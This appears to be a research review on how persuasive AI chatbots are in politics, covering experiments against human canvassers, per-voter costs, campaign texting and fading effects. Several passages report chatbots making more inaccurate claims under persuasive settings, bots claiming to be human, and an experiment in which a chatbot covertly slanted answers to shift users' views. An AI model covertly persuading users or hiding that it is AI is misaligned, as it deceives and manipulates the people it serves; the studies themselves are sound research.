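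The researchers helped the experts prepare and rewarded them for persuading people. The debaters voted on which issues everyone would argue about and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. Debaters and tournament winners earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to AI, and the best persuader in each expert group won £1,000. Despite their long experience, the canvassers were not visibly more persuasive than gifted amateurs, perhaps because canvassers are used to talking to people in person.

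An average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The highest estimate, for a debater, was 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which makes outstanding individuals harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (some debaters had two) were significantly above AI's average, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if every human had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

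AI also got more people to switch sides. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of humans. These shares include anyone who would have switched after any conversation, but the gap between AI and humans is still large.

People can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

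Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts rather than more donors. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to, which is a little surprising because its instructions were about facts. The sum was small, and participants had only just received it. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account could be much harder.

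### Why AI is ahead

To find out why AI was more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by making the debaters more persuasive and the AI less so. First they coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

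After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims. Their persuasive effect reached 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but this was only about 1 point higher than before, a difference that could easily be chance. AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length and wait as long as they did before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

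The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

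This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because the researchers never assigned the number of claims at random and slowing the AI also changed the rhythm of the conversation. They also can't say why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without thinking much about its contents.

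When slowed to human speed, the AI matched the coached debaters, who had about twice the persuasive effect of the random laypeople. So AI is much more persuasive than an ordinary person, even without its advantage in speed and length.

How much each side wrote may also help explain the earlier draws. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, and its human opponents wrote more. If the number of claims matters as much as the later experiments suggest, this limit put GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

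The American experiments fit this explanation less well. Chen and colleagues gave half their chatbots the same kind of instruction to rely on information. In the November experiment, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. They then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change, but calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone their state representative, were strongly associated with it. The calls to action may not have caused the change, however, since a chatbot may suggest phoning a representative only when the person already seems to agree.

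The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because one counts claims and the other rates how prominent the sources and numbers are. Still, telling a model to use more facts doesn't work for every model.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025 had already suggested that the number of claims helps explain how persuasive a model is. The researchers mainly wanted to find out which features make a model persuasive, so they tested 19 models on 707 political issues and compared the effects of size, training, instructions and personal information.

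| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used in the main training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

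Post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, can make a large difference to how persuasive the model is. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each draft reply would change the listener's mind, and used it to pick the best ones.

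Hackenburg and colleagues report that picking replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the largest model, or the cooperation of a company that might refuse to help. Even without this method, the small model's 6 points compare well with the 4.7 that random laypeople achieved in 2026. The comparison is rough because the issues and control conversations differed, but it suggests that cheap models had become as persuasive as laypeople by early 2025.

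Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points and make 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

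The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A campaign could therefore spread a lot of false information without deciding to lie, just by choosing the settings that persuade the most people.

Listeners don't provide much of a check on false claims either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly the listener felt the persuader had made things up. All of this makes a given amount of persuasion more worrying, though it doesn't affect whether AI is as persuasive as an ordinary person.

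### What is left of "personalised"

People who worry about AI persuasion often describe it as millions of personalised conversations. "Personalised" can mean that the AI has information about someone in advance and chooses its arguments to suit them, or just that it responds to what the person says. The evidence that having personal information makes AI more persuasive is weak.

An early test, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's messages tailored to people's personal attributes were no more persuasive than its generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed that they had tried only one model and one way of instructing it, and that tailoring might work with better models or methods.

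The 2025 experiments were large enough to detect even a small benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the person's starting attitude and their written reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations labelled with nine further facts, such as age and party, and used the same information to choose between draft replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an improvement of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point. The debate experiment with GPT-4 has since been corrected and no longer contradicts these results.

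Conversation makes a much bigger difference than personal information. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the gain was 52%. Some of this gain probably comes from the extra material in a conversation rather than the model's ability to respond. Personal information may add so little partly because a chatbot can learn what matters to someone by asking.

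A campaign wouldn't need a file on every voter to persuade people on a mass scale, because giving a chatbot the same instructions for everyone works nearly as well as tailoring them to each person. So restricting campaigns' access to personal data probably wouldn't make their chatbots much less convincing, although the data could still help campaigns decide whom to contact.

### A floor, for people willing to talk

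In a text conversation about a policy with a willing stranger, a good chatbot can now be expected to be at least as persuasive as an average adult. In the best test, it was nearly three times as persuasive. The premise is well supported in this setting, and the 13-point figure is the better guide to what current models can do.

The willing participants were a fairly specific group. Those in the 2026 experiments were adults fluent in English who had signed up to Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They earned about £12 an hour, and many took part in several sessions. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check that they were engaging with the task. The 2025 experiments recruited UK adults from Prolific, and Chen and colleagues also used the site. Most participants in the meta-analysis came from similar websites in the US.

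Within this group, AI's lead held across most types of people. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 subgroups by demographics, politics and psychology, and AI was significantly ahead in 45. Its lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). The lead remained when the researchers looked only at each person's first session, so experienced survey-takers don't explain it.

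The experiments leave out people who would never agree to such a conversation. They also leave out spoken and face-to-face persuasion, and decisions with higher stakes than a £1 donation, such as how to vote. The 13 points are for attitudes measured immediately after the conversation, and most of the effect had faded ten months later.

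## What does it cost to reach and persuade one person?

Generating a chatbot's side of a conversation costs a few cents, but getting a stranger to take part costs far more. Every participant in these experiments had already agreed to talk, whereas a campaign has to find such people and usually pay to reach them. Simon calls AI persuasion "dirt cheap", at least in theory, and the second premise of the argument is that one more conversation costs almost nothing. That premise is true only of the cost of generating the chatbot's messages.

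### Buying conversations with adverts

The most detailed estimate comes from a small test that Chen and colleagues ran after their 2025 persuasion experiments. They spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. This produced 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. The language model cost about another $0.05 per conversation, for a total of about $3.68.

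To turn this into a cost per persuaded person, the researchers needed to know how many conversations it takes to win someone over. In their first experiment, on lower college fees for immigrants living in the US illegally, the rise of about 13 percentage points in support had shrunk to about 5 a month later. The researchers used the lasting figure. If 100 conversations leave 5 more supporters than there would otherwise have been, each new supporter takes 20 conversations:

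> cost per persuaded person = cost per conversation ÷ lasting rise in the share of supporters = $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

Two other ways of finding an audience were cheaper. A second set of Meta adverts, which offered people $1 to chat, produced 102 conversations for $96.35 in adverts and $168 in gift cards. Including the model's cost, this came to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per persuaded person. On the survey site Prolific, a conversation cost about $2.39, including the participant's payment and the site's fees, or $48 per persuaded person. The researchers estimated that unskippable YouTube adverts cost $100 per persuaded person.

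The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published the research. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published range for chatbots as $48 to $75, so the estimate barely changed.

These figures are less precise than they look. The $74 is based on only 55 conversations, and if people decide independently whether to chat, chance alone could have put it anywhere from about $57 to $98. The researchers also counted a conversation after the user's first message, whereas participants in the first experiment typically took four turns and wrote about 100 words. Of the 102 people who chatted for $1, 29 never wrote a second message. Counting only the other 73 raises the cost per persuaded person on that route from $53 to about $73.

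Winning an actual vote would probably cost more than $74. Chen and colleagues call the people they persuaded "votes", but these people only changed their answers to a survey question about college fees. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour, but it also cites research in other fields where effects on attitudes and behaviour didn't match. Views of candidates may also be harder to shift than views of policies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, and chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters by 2.3.

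### Why a cheaper model hardly changes the bill

The model accounts for 1.4% of the $3.68. If the model were free, the cost per persuaded person would fall from $74 to $73. Falling AI prices have made conversations much cheaper to generate, but they barely reduce the total cost of a campaign that spends nearly all its money on finding people to talk to.

The same arithmetic makes it sensible to use an expensive model. A model that cost ten times as much would raise the total cost per conversation by 12%, from $3.68 to $4.13, so it would pay for itself if it persuaded just over 12% more people. Campaigns that pay to reach their audience can therefore afford the most persuasive model available.

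Using AI instead of human persuaders saves money only on the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary people £12 an hour. At that rate, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80, or very roughly $3.70, which is about what Chen and colleagues spent on adverts to find each listener. Replacing an ordinary person with a chatbot would about halve the total cost, and replacing one of the professional canvassers, who earned £140 an hour, would cut it by more than 90%. Even with a chatbot, a campaign can't get the total below the price of the adverts.

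*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that cheap chatbots let a campaign with little money offer the kind of personal engagement that used to require a large budget and staff. That seems right about staff, but such a campaign still has to pay to reach people in the same market as its rivals. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle.

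### The adverts took a discount and the chatbot didn't

The finding that chatbots are cheaper than video adverts depends on an uneven assumption about how people behave outside an experiment. Participants had to watch the video and were told to give it careful attention, whereas someone waiting for a YouTube clip to start can look away. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the experimental effect an unskippable YouTube advert would keep in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

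Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they left the chatbot's effect at 100% of its experimental size, which they acknowledge may overstate what the chatbot would achieve.

Practitioners put the price of YouTube adverts in the 2024 election at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. If 1% of an advert's 5-point effect lasts, it takes 2,000 views to win one supporter, which gives the $100 figure. If 14% lasts, it takes about 143 views and costs $7. If 14% of the chatbot's effect lasts, that effect falls from 5 points to 0.7, and winning one supporter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.007, or about $526.

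| Route | Cost of one contact | Cost per persuaded person, as estimated | Cost per persuaded person, if both keep 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The last column reverses the result. The calculation gives a conversation with an unpaid Meta user the same lasting effect as a video advert, but the conversation costs about 74 times as much to arrange. With any equal discount, it therefore also costs about 74 times as much per persuaded person.

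However, an equal discount is probably too large for the chatbot. The experts were asked about video adverts, which lose much of their effect because many viewers ignore them. The $3.68 already includes the cost of showing Meta adverts to people who ignore them and never start a conversation, and anyone who types a reply is at least somewhat attentive.

But it is too generous to assume that the chatbot keeps its whole effect. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Nobody has measured the share of the effect that the chatbot keeps, which lies somewhere between 14% and 100%, or perhaps below 14%.

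Video adverts are still cheaper per persuaded person on most assumptions. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect and costs $74 per persuaded person, adverts are cheaper as long as they keep more than about 1.4% of their effect. The chatbot is cheaper only if the most pessimistic of the experts was roughly right about adverts.

Google's own price range for these adverts is $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand viewings, far below $50. At those prices, an advert would cost between about $5 and $16 per persuaded person even if it kept only 1% of its effect. However, the 5-point lasting effect comes from a three-minute video that the researchers had picked for its persuasiveness, and people may forget a 30-second advert sooner.

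In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, which used newer models, chatbots raised support for the same policy by 20 percentage points and an advert raised it by 13.5. If the lasting effects differ in the same proportion, the chatbot's cost falls from $526 to about $355, still far above $7.

### Running out of people who will chat

A low price is of limited use if a campaign can reach only a few people at that price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US. A campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters, and would then have to find people outside Prolific.

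Meta has a much larger audience, but few of its users want to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advert to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would produce 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people. At the prices they paid, this would cost about $4.2 million. A national campaign could easily afford that, but it probably couldn't persuade many more people this way, since it would already have shown the advert to about half of the country's adults.

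The prices probably wouldn't stay this low, either. The researchers think 57,000 may be an upper limit, because a university ran the adverts and people respond better to universities than to most other organisations. The keenest people are also likely to answer first, so the next thousand conversations should cost more than the last.

Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional campaigning is much easier to scale up, but their own assumptions don't support this very strongly. They estimate that a month of YouTube adverts would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, or about 0.05% of the audience, compared with 0.04% on Meta. The large advantage appears only when the discounts change. If both methods keep 14% of their effects, the YouTube campaign persuades 294,000 people and the Meta campaign about 8,000.

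### What a million texts would achieve

CBS News reports that several campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections had AI chatbots text voters and answer anyone who replied. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains such chatbots, sent over 3 million texts that led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%.

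At Parsi's rate, a campaign that sent a million texts could expect:

> 1,000,000 texts × 1.7% who engage = 17,000 conversations
>
> 17,000 conversations × 5% lasting effect = 850 net supporters

Vector's rate would produce about 12,000 conversations and 580 supporters. At Parsi's rate, a million texts would produce about 120 supporters if the chatbot kept only 14% of the effect it had in the experiment. At the full effect, Parsi's 400 conversations would have won him about 20 supporters.

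The cost depends on the price of a text. At an assumed 3 cents each, a million texts cost $30,000, and running the model for the 17,000 conversations adds $850. That is about $36 for each of the 850 supporters, half of what the unpaid Meta adverts cost. Texting is cheaper than the adverts if a text costs less than about 6 cents. If the effect is only 14% as large, the cost per supporter rises to about $260.

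The chatbot still makes a difference here, since one person holding 20 conversations a day would need more than three years to hold 17,000. With AI handling the conversations, the campaign is limited instead by the 983,000 people who didn't engage. Doubling the reply rate would double the number of supporters, while making the model free would cut costs by less than 3%.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. He described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never discussed with anyone. An hour of texting may include long gaps, and Santalucia's firm sells the service. But if the figure is right, a million texts would produce 1,700 to 3,400 of these conversations, more than any canvasser could hold in a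 season.

None of these campaigns has shown that the conversations changed anyone's mind, which would require comparing repliers with a similar group who received no texts. One supplier, Convos.ai, uses its system to rate each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). These ratings help a campaign decide whom to contact again, but they don't measure how much anyone's views changed. The people who reply may also be unusual. If most of them already support the candidate, there are few to convert, and if many are opponents looking for an argument, a 5-point effect is optimistic.

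Campaigns may also add automated checks and human follow-up to the chatbot's conversations. Vector has a second model check each reply for incorrect information before it goes out, which adds a delay but probably little cost. Parsi personally called everyone who had expressed concern about the chatbot, and his campaign planned to have human phone bankers follow up on the conversations. These calls take staff time, so the marginal cost in practice is higher than the 5 cents for the model.

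The use of AI may itself put people off. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) report from an experiment in the US and UK that people judge outreach more harshly when it tries to persuade them and when it uses AI. This would probably reduce the number of replies more than it would make the later conversations less persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the half of the chatbots that identified themselves as AI were as persuasive as the half that claimed to be human. A campaign that hides its use of AI might therefore get more replies. According to CBS News, most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI.

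### AI phone calls

AI can now phone people as well as text them, and a ringing phone is harder to ignore. *The sound of persuasion*, an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, tested AI phone calls on about 4,300 US adults, mainly to find out whether a male or a female voice would be more persuasive.

*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, describes an experiment in which an AI system called each participant for two or three minutes about either defence spending or government help for the poor. The system, which used one of 14 synthetic voices, asked for the participant's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. It turned the participant's speech into text, passed it to the language model GPT-4o, and read the reply aloud.

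On average, people moved towards the AI's position, more on defence than on help for the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. So a fairly old AI model can change opinions in a very short phone call, which extends the evidence beyond text.

The study doesn't measure the cost of reaching people, though. The participants had agreed to take part, and they knew in advance that they would be dealing with AI. A campaign calling strangers would have to get them to pick up, and then keep them from hanging up when they heard a synthetic voice. If 2% stayed on the line, a million calls would produce 20,000 conversations, only slightly more than a million texts would. If 10% stayed on, there would be 100,000 conversations, and calling would be a much more serious method of persuasion. Public experiments with volunteers can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

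David Rand, who has worked on large experiments with persuasive chatbots, makes a similar point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). He expects chatbots to become increasingly important in campaigns, but says they can persuade only people who engage with them, and that getting people to engage is hard. This may partly answer Tadepalli's question of why such a persuasive technology has had so little visible effect outside the laboratory.

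### Persuading people through a chatbot they already use

A company that runs a popular chatbot pays almost nothing for exposure because its users start the conversations themselves. If each conversation cost only the model's 5 cents and had the full 5-point effect, persuading one person would cost $1. If the effect were discounted to 14% of that size, the cost would be about $7, the same as for a YouTube advert. The premise of near-zero cost is most plausible for this route, but only the chatbot's owner or someone who can secretly alter the chatbot can use it.

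Persuading people through a chatbot is difficult because they open it for help with an email or a recipe, not to hear a political argument. If the owner interrupted them with a speech about taxes, the attempt would be obvious and would drive people away. A subtler owner would wait for the subject to come up and then slant the answer.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested this subtler method by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

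Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 1,050 people, which makes an effect of 0.034 hard to distinguish from no effect.

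Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, whereas a survey experiment puts them straight into one. The rough rule that the average change equals exposure multiplied by effect shows how this could produce the result. Suppose a stealthy exchange about the policy is as persuasive as the open conversation. The average shift would then be 0.034 if only about one participant in eleven ever had such an exchange:

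> 0.094 × 0.36 ≈ 0.034

Low exposure may be only part of the explanation. To hide its persuasion, the chatbot had to work its arguments into answers to other questions, and it may have had room for only one or two. The number of factual claims seems to matter a great deal in openly persuasive conversations, so a chatbot that hides its persuasion would lose much of what makes AI persuasive. If its exchanges were half as persuasive as the open conversation, about one participant in five would have had to have such an exchange to account for the result. Timing may also have mattered, because the open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use and its effect had less time to fade.

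The result weakens Chen and colleagues' 2025 prediction that chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users came to trust and feel attached to them. Eight weeks of regular use would have given some of that trust time to develop, but any that developed wasn't enough to make up for the lack of opportunities to argue.

Stealth persuasion can be cheap per person persuaded even when its effect is tiny. Among 10 million users who disagreed with the owner about a policy, a 1-point shift would amount to 100,000 people, and the owner would have paid almost nothing to reach them. Persuading the same number through unpaid Meta adverts would cost $7.4 million, even at the chatbot's full effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that stealth persuasion has little effect on the average user, but weaker evidence that it is a poor use of money, since even a negligible average effect may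 be worth having when the audience is free. The main risk to the owner would be discovery, which could lose it far more users than it had persuaded.

### When users bring up politics themselves

Kalla's experiment covered one economic policy, which most people probably have little reason to discuss with a chatbot in any two-month period. But in an election, people have to decide by a fixed date and may ask a chatbot for help. Asking whom to vote for invites the kind of open conversation that had the large effect.

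It is unclear how many people do this. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for information about elections, depending on how the question was worded. Even 8% is several times the share of people who replied to the campaign texts, and no campaign had to contact these AI users.

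Some of these people also ask chatbots to help them choose a candidate. In a Yale University study of about 2,500 people in 35 US states in October 2026, 36% did so, according to the Asharq Al-Awsat newspaper report *دراسة أميركية*. The participants all used chatbots at least weekly and had signed up for a study of chatbots and the election, so the share among all voters must be much lower.

Grok was the only chatbot that recommended a candidate with any regularity before users had said anything about their own views, doing so in 14% of those conversations. After users had shared their political positions, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

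The Princeton researchers found much more reluctance. In the last four days before the midterms, they put the same political questions to ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. The difference is probably because the Yale participants could discuss their positions at length with the chatbot, which gave it much more to match against the candidates' programmes. The Princeton questions were fixed and typically named one concern, such as the cost of living, before asking whom to vote for.

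A recommendation that matches someone's stated views isn't necessarily an attempt to change them, and the same is true of the slant the Princeton researchers detected. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. That would tend to confirm people's opinions rather than change them, and it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so it does little for either side overall.

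These studies matter for the cost of persuasion because they show that some people ask chatbots for political advice, so no one has to pay to reach them. If 8% of the roughly 260 million American adults consulted a chatbot about an election, and every chatbot pushed the same candidate with a lasting 5-point effect, about a million people would change sides. This example is exaggerated, because several competing companies run these chatbots and opinions of candidates seem to move less than opinions of policies. But it shows why the eight-week experiment can't rule out a larger effect in the weeks before an election.

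The experiment also leaves out chatbots that raise political subjects themselves and AI companions that people confide in for years. Barnes worried most about people's relationships with companions. A companion would have many more chances to steer the conversation than an assistant used for spreadsheets, and its user might not mind.

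## Do small shifts across millions of conversations add up?

A campaign that gets people talking still needs the effects of its conversations to add up. Bocconi University writes in a summary of a persuasion experiment that a 5-point swing across millions of voters can decide an election. These points measure attitude, not a share of voters. The claim is true if every conversation keeps its full effect until polling day, but people may have heard the arguments before, may forget them within weeks, or may talk to the other side's chatbot the next evening.

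### Larger models run into a ceiling

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much more persuasive models become as they grow. They had 24 models write arguments of about 200 words on ten US policy issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and they assumed that the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had at least 300 billion. 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on an issue, most of them after reading one argument by a model or a human.

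A model of average size shifted attitudes by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns:

> extra effect = 1.26 × ln(size of larger model ÷ size of smaller model)

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore adds 1.26 × 2.30 ≈ 2.9 points, whether the model grows from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. A curve that flattens even sooner fitted the results slightly better. Under that curve, growing from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion would add less than 1 point.

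The likely reason is that a short argument leaves little room for brilliance. The researchers scored the messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the side they were assigned. The best models already had full marks, and after the researchers adjusted for these scores, model size no longer made a significant difference.

The estimated ceiling of about 12 points applied to single messages from models that nobody had trained to persuade. Later experiments with conversations exceeded it, mainly through post-training and better instructions rather than larger models. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26 points. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive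 messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Making a model larger adds less and less to its persuasiveness. This weakens forecasts of superhuman persuasion, but not an argument about large numbers of ordinary conversations. Even a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus.

### A second conversation with the same person

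Diminishing returns matter more if a campaign has to keep talking to the same people. Very little evidence exists on what a second or tenth conversation about the same subject achieves. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated conversations with AI, collected because existing studies often measure attitudes only once, right after a single conversation. In the 2026 experiments, participants could return for several sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

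Even if later conversations were as effective as the first, fading would limit the total shift. Suppose each monthly conversation with a chatbot shifts someone by 10 points, and half of any shift disappears every month. The shift is 10 points after the first conversation, 5 + 10 = 15 after the second, and 7.5 + 10 = 17.5 after the third. It never exceeds 20, so a year of monthly conversations would have about twice the effect of one. Real effects seem to fade more slowly after the first month, so the limit would be higher, but still far below twelve times the effect of one conversation.

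Later conversations may well be less effective than the first. If AI persuades mainly by telling people things they hadn't heard, it will have less to add each time. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests this, although ten quiz questions can't rule out Barnes's idea that an AI gains influence over many hours. On present evidence, a campaign that can hold 200,000 conversations would probably do better to talk to 200,000 people once than to 20,000 people ten times.

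### Voters who have heard it all before

Some audiences have heard most of the arguments before they talk to a chatbot. The best evidence comes from experiments that David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and others published in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that supported one candidate, and then rated their preference again.

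About two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 people took part in the American experiment with Harris and Trump chatbots that CBS News described. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives 2.3 in Polskie Radio's *AI chatbots found to influence voters more than traditional ads* (2025). In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

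Rand's explanation, in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, is that Americans already knew the candidates very well and US media saturate people with information about them, while Canadian campaigns begin only shortly before the vote. He adds that people respond less to new evidence when they have already heard more arguments and evidence.

Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by 78% in Poland and by more than half in Canada, which suggests that it persuaded people mainly by giving them new information. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, a subject few voters had spent years arguing about. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade, according to Scientific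 American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

The difference between the two American results might have the same cause. By September 2024, voters had been hearing about Trump as a candidate for nine years, but Harris had led her party's campaign for only a few weeks, so a chatbot could tell them more new things about her. Models may also be better at arguing for Democrats, as Chen and colleagues found on policy issues.

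The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the US also differs from Canada and Poland in how polarised it is and how many parties compete. Timing alone doesn't explain the gap, because the Canadians took part in the last week of their campaign and the Poles in the last two weeks, when they should have been harder to persuade than Americans with two months to go.

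If Rand is right, mass persuasion should be weakest in the contests that get the most attention. It should work better in local elections, party primaries and referendums on unfamiliar questions, where a few thousand votes can also be enough to win. AI's effect could also shrink with repetition, since voters who have already had several fact-filled conversations will find less that is new in the next one.

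### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had taken part in their latest experiments to answer the questions again. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people did so, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
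| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

AI had kept about 14% of its effect. The human persuaders' remaining effect of 0.4 points was indistinguishable from zero (confidence interval −1.1 to 1.9), while AI's interval, 0.4 to 3.3, only just excluded zero. The researchers also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time.

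Most of the fading probably happens early. If AI's effect had shrunk by the same proportion each month, from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months, about 83% of it would have remained after the first. But Rand told AFP that after one month about half the effect remained in the earlier British experiments, and a third in the American ones. Comparing different experiments is rough, but it suggests that much of the shift in opinion fades within weeks and a small part lasts for months.

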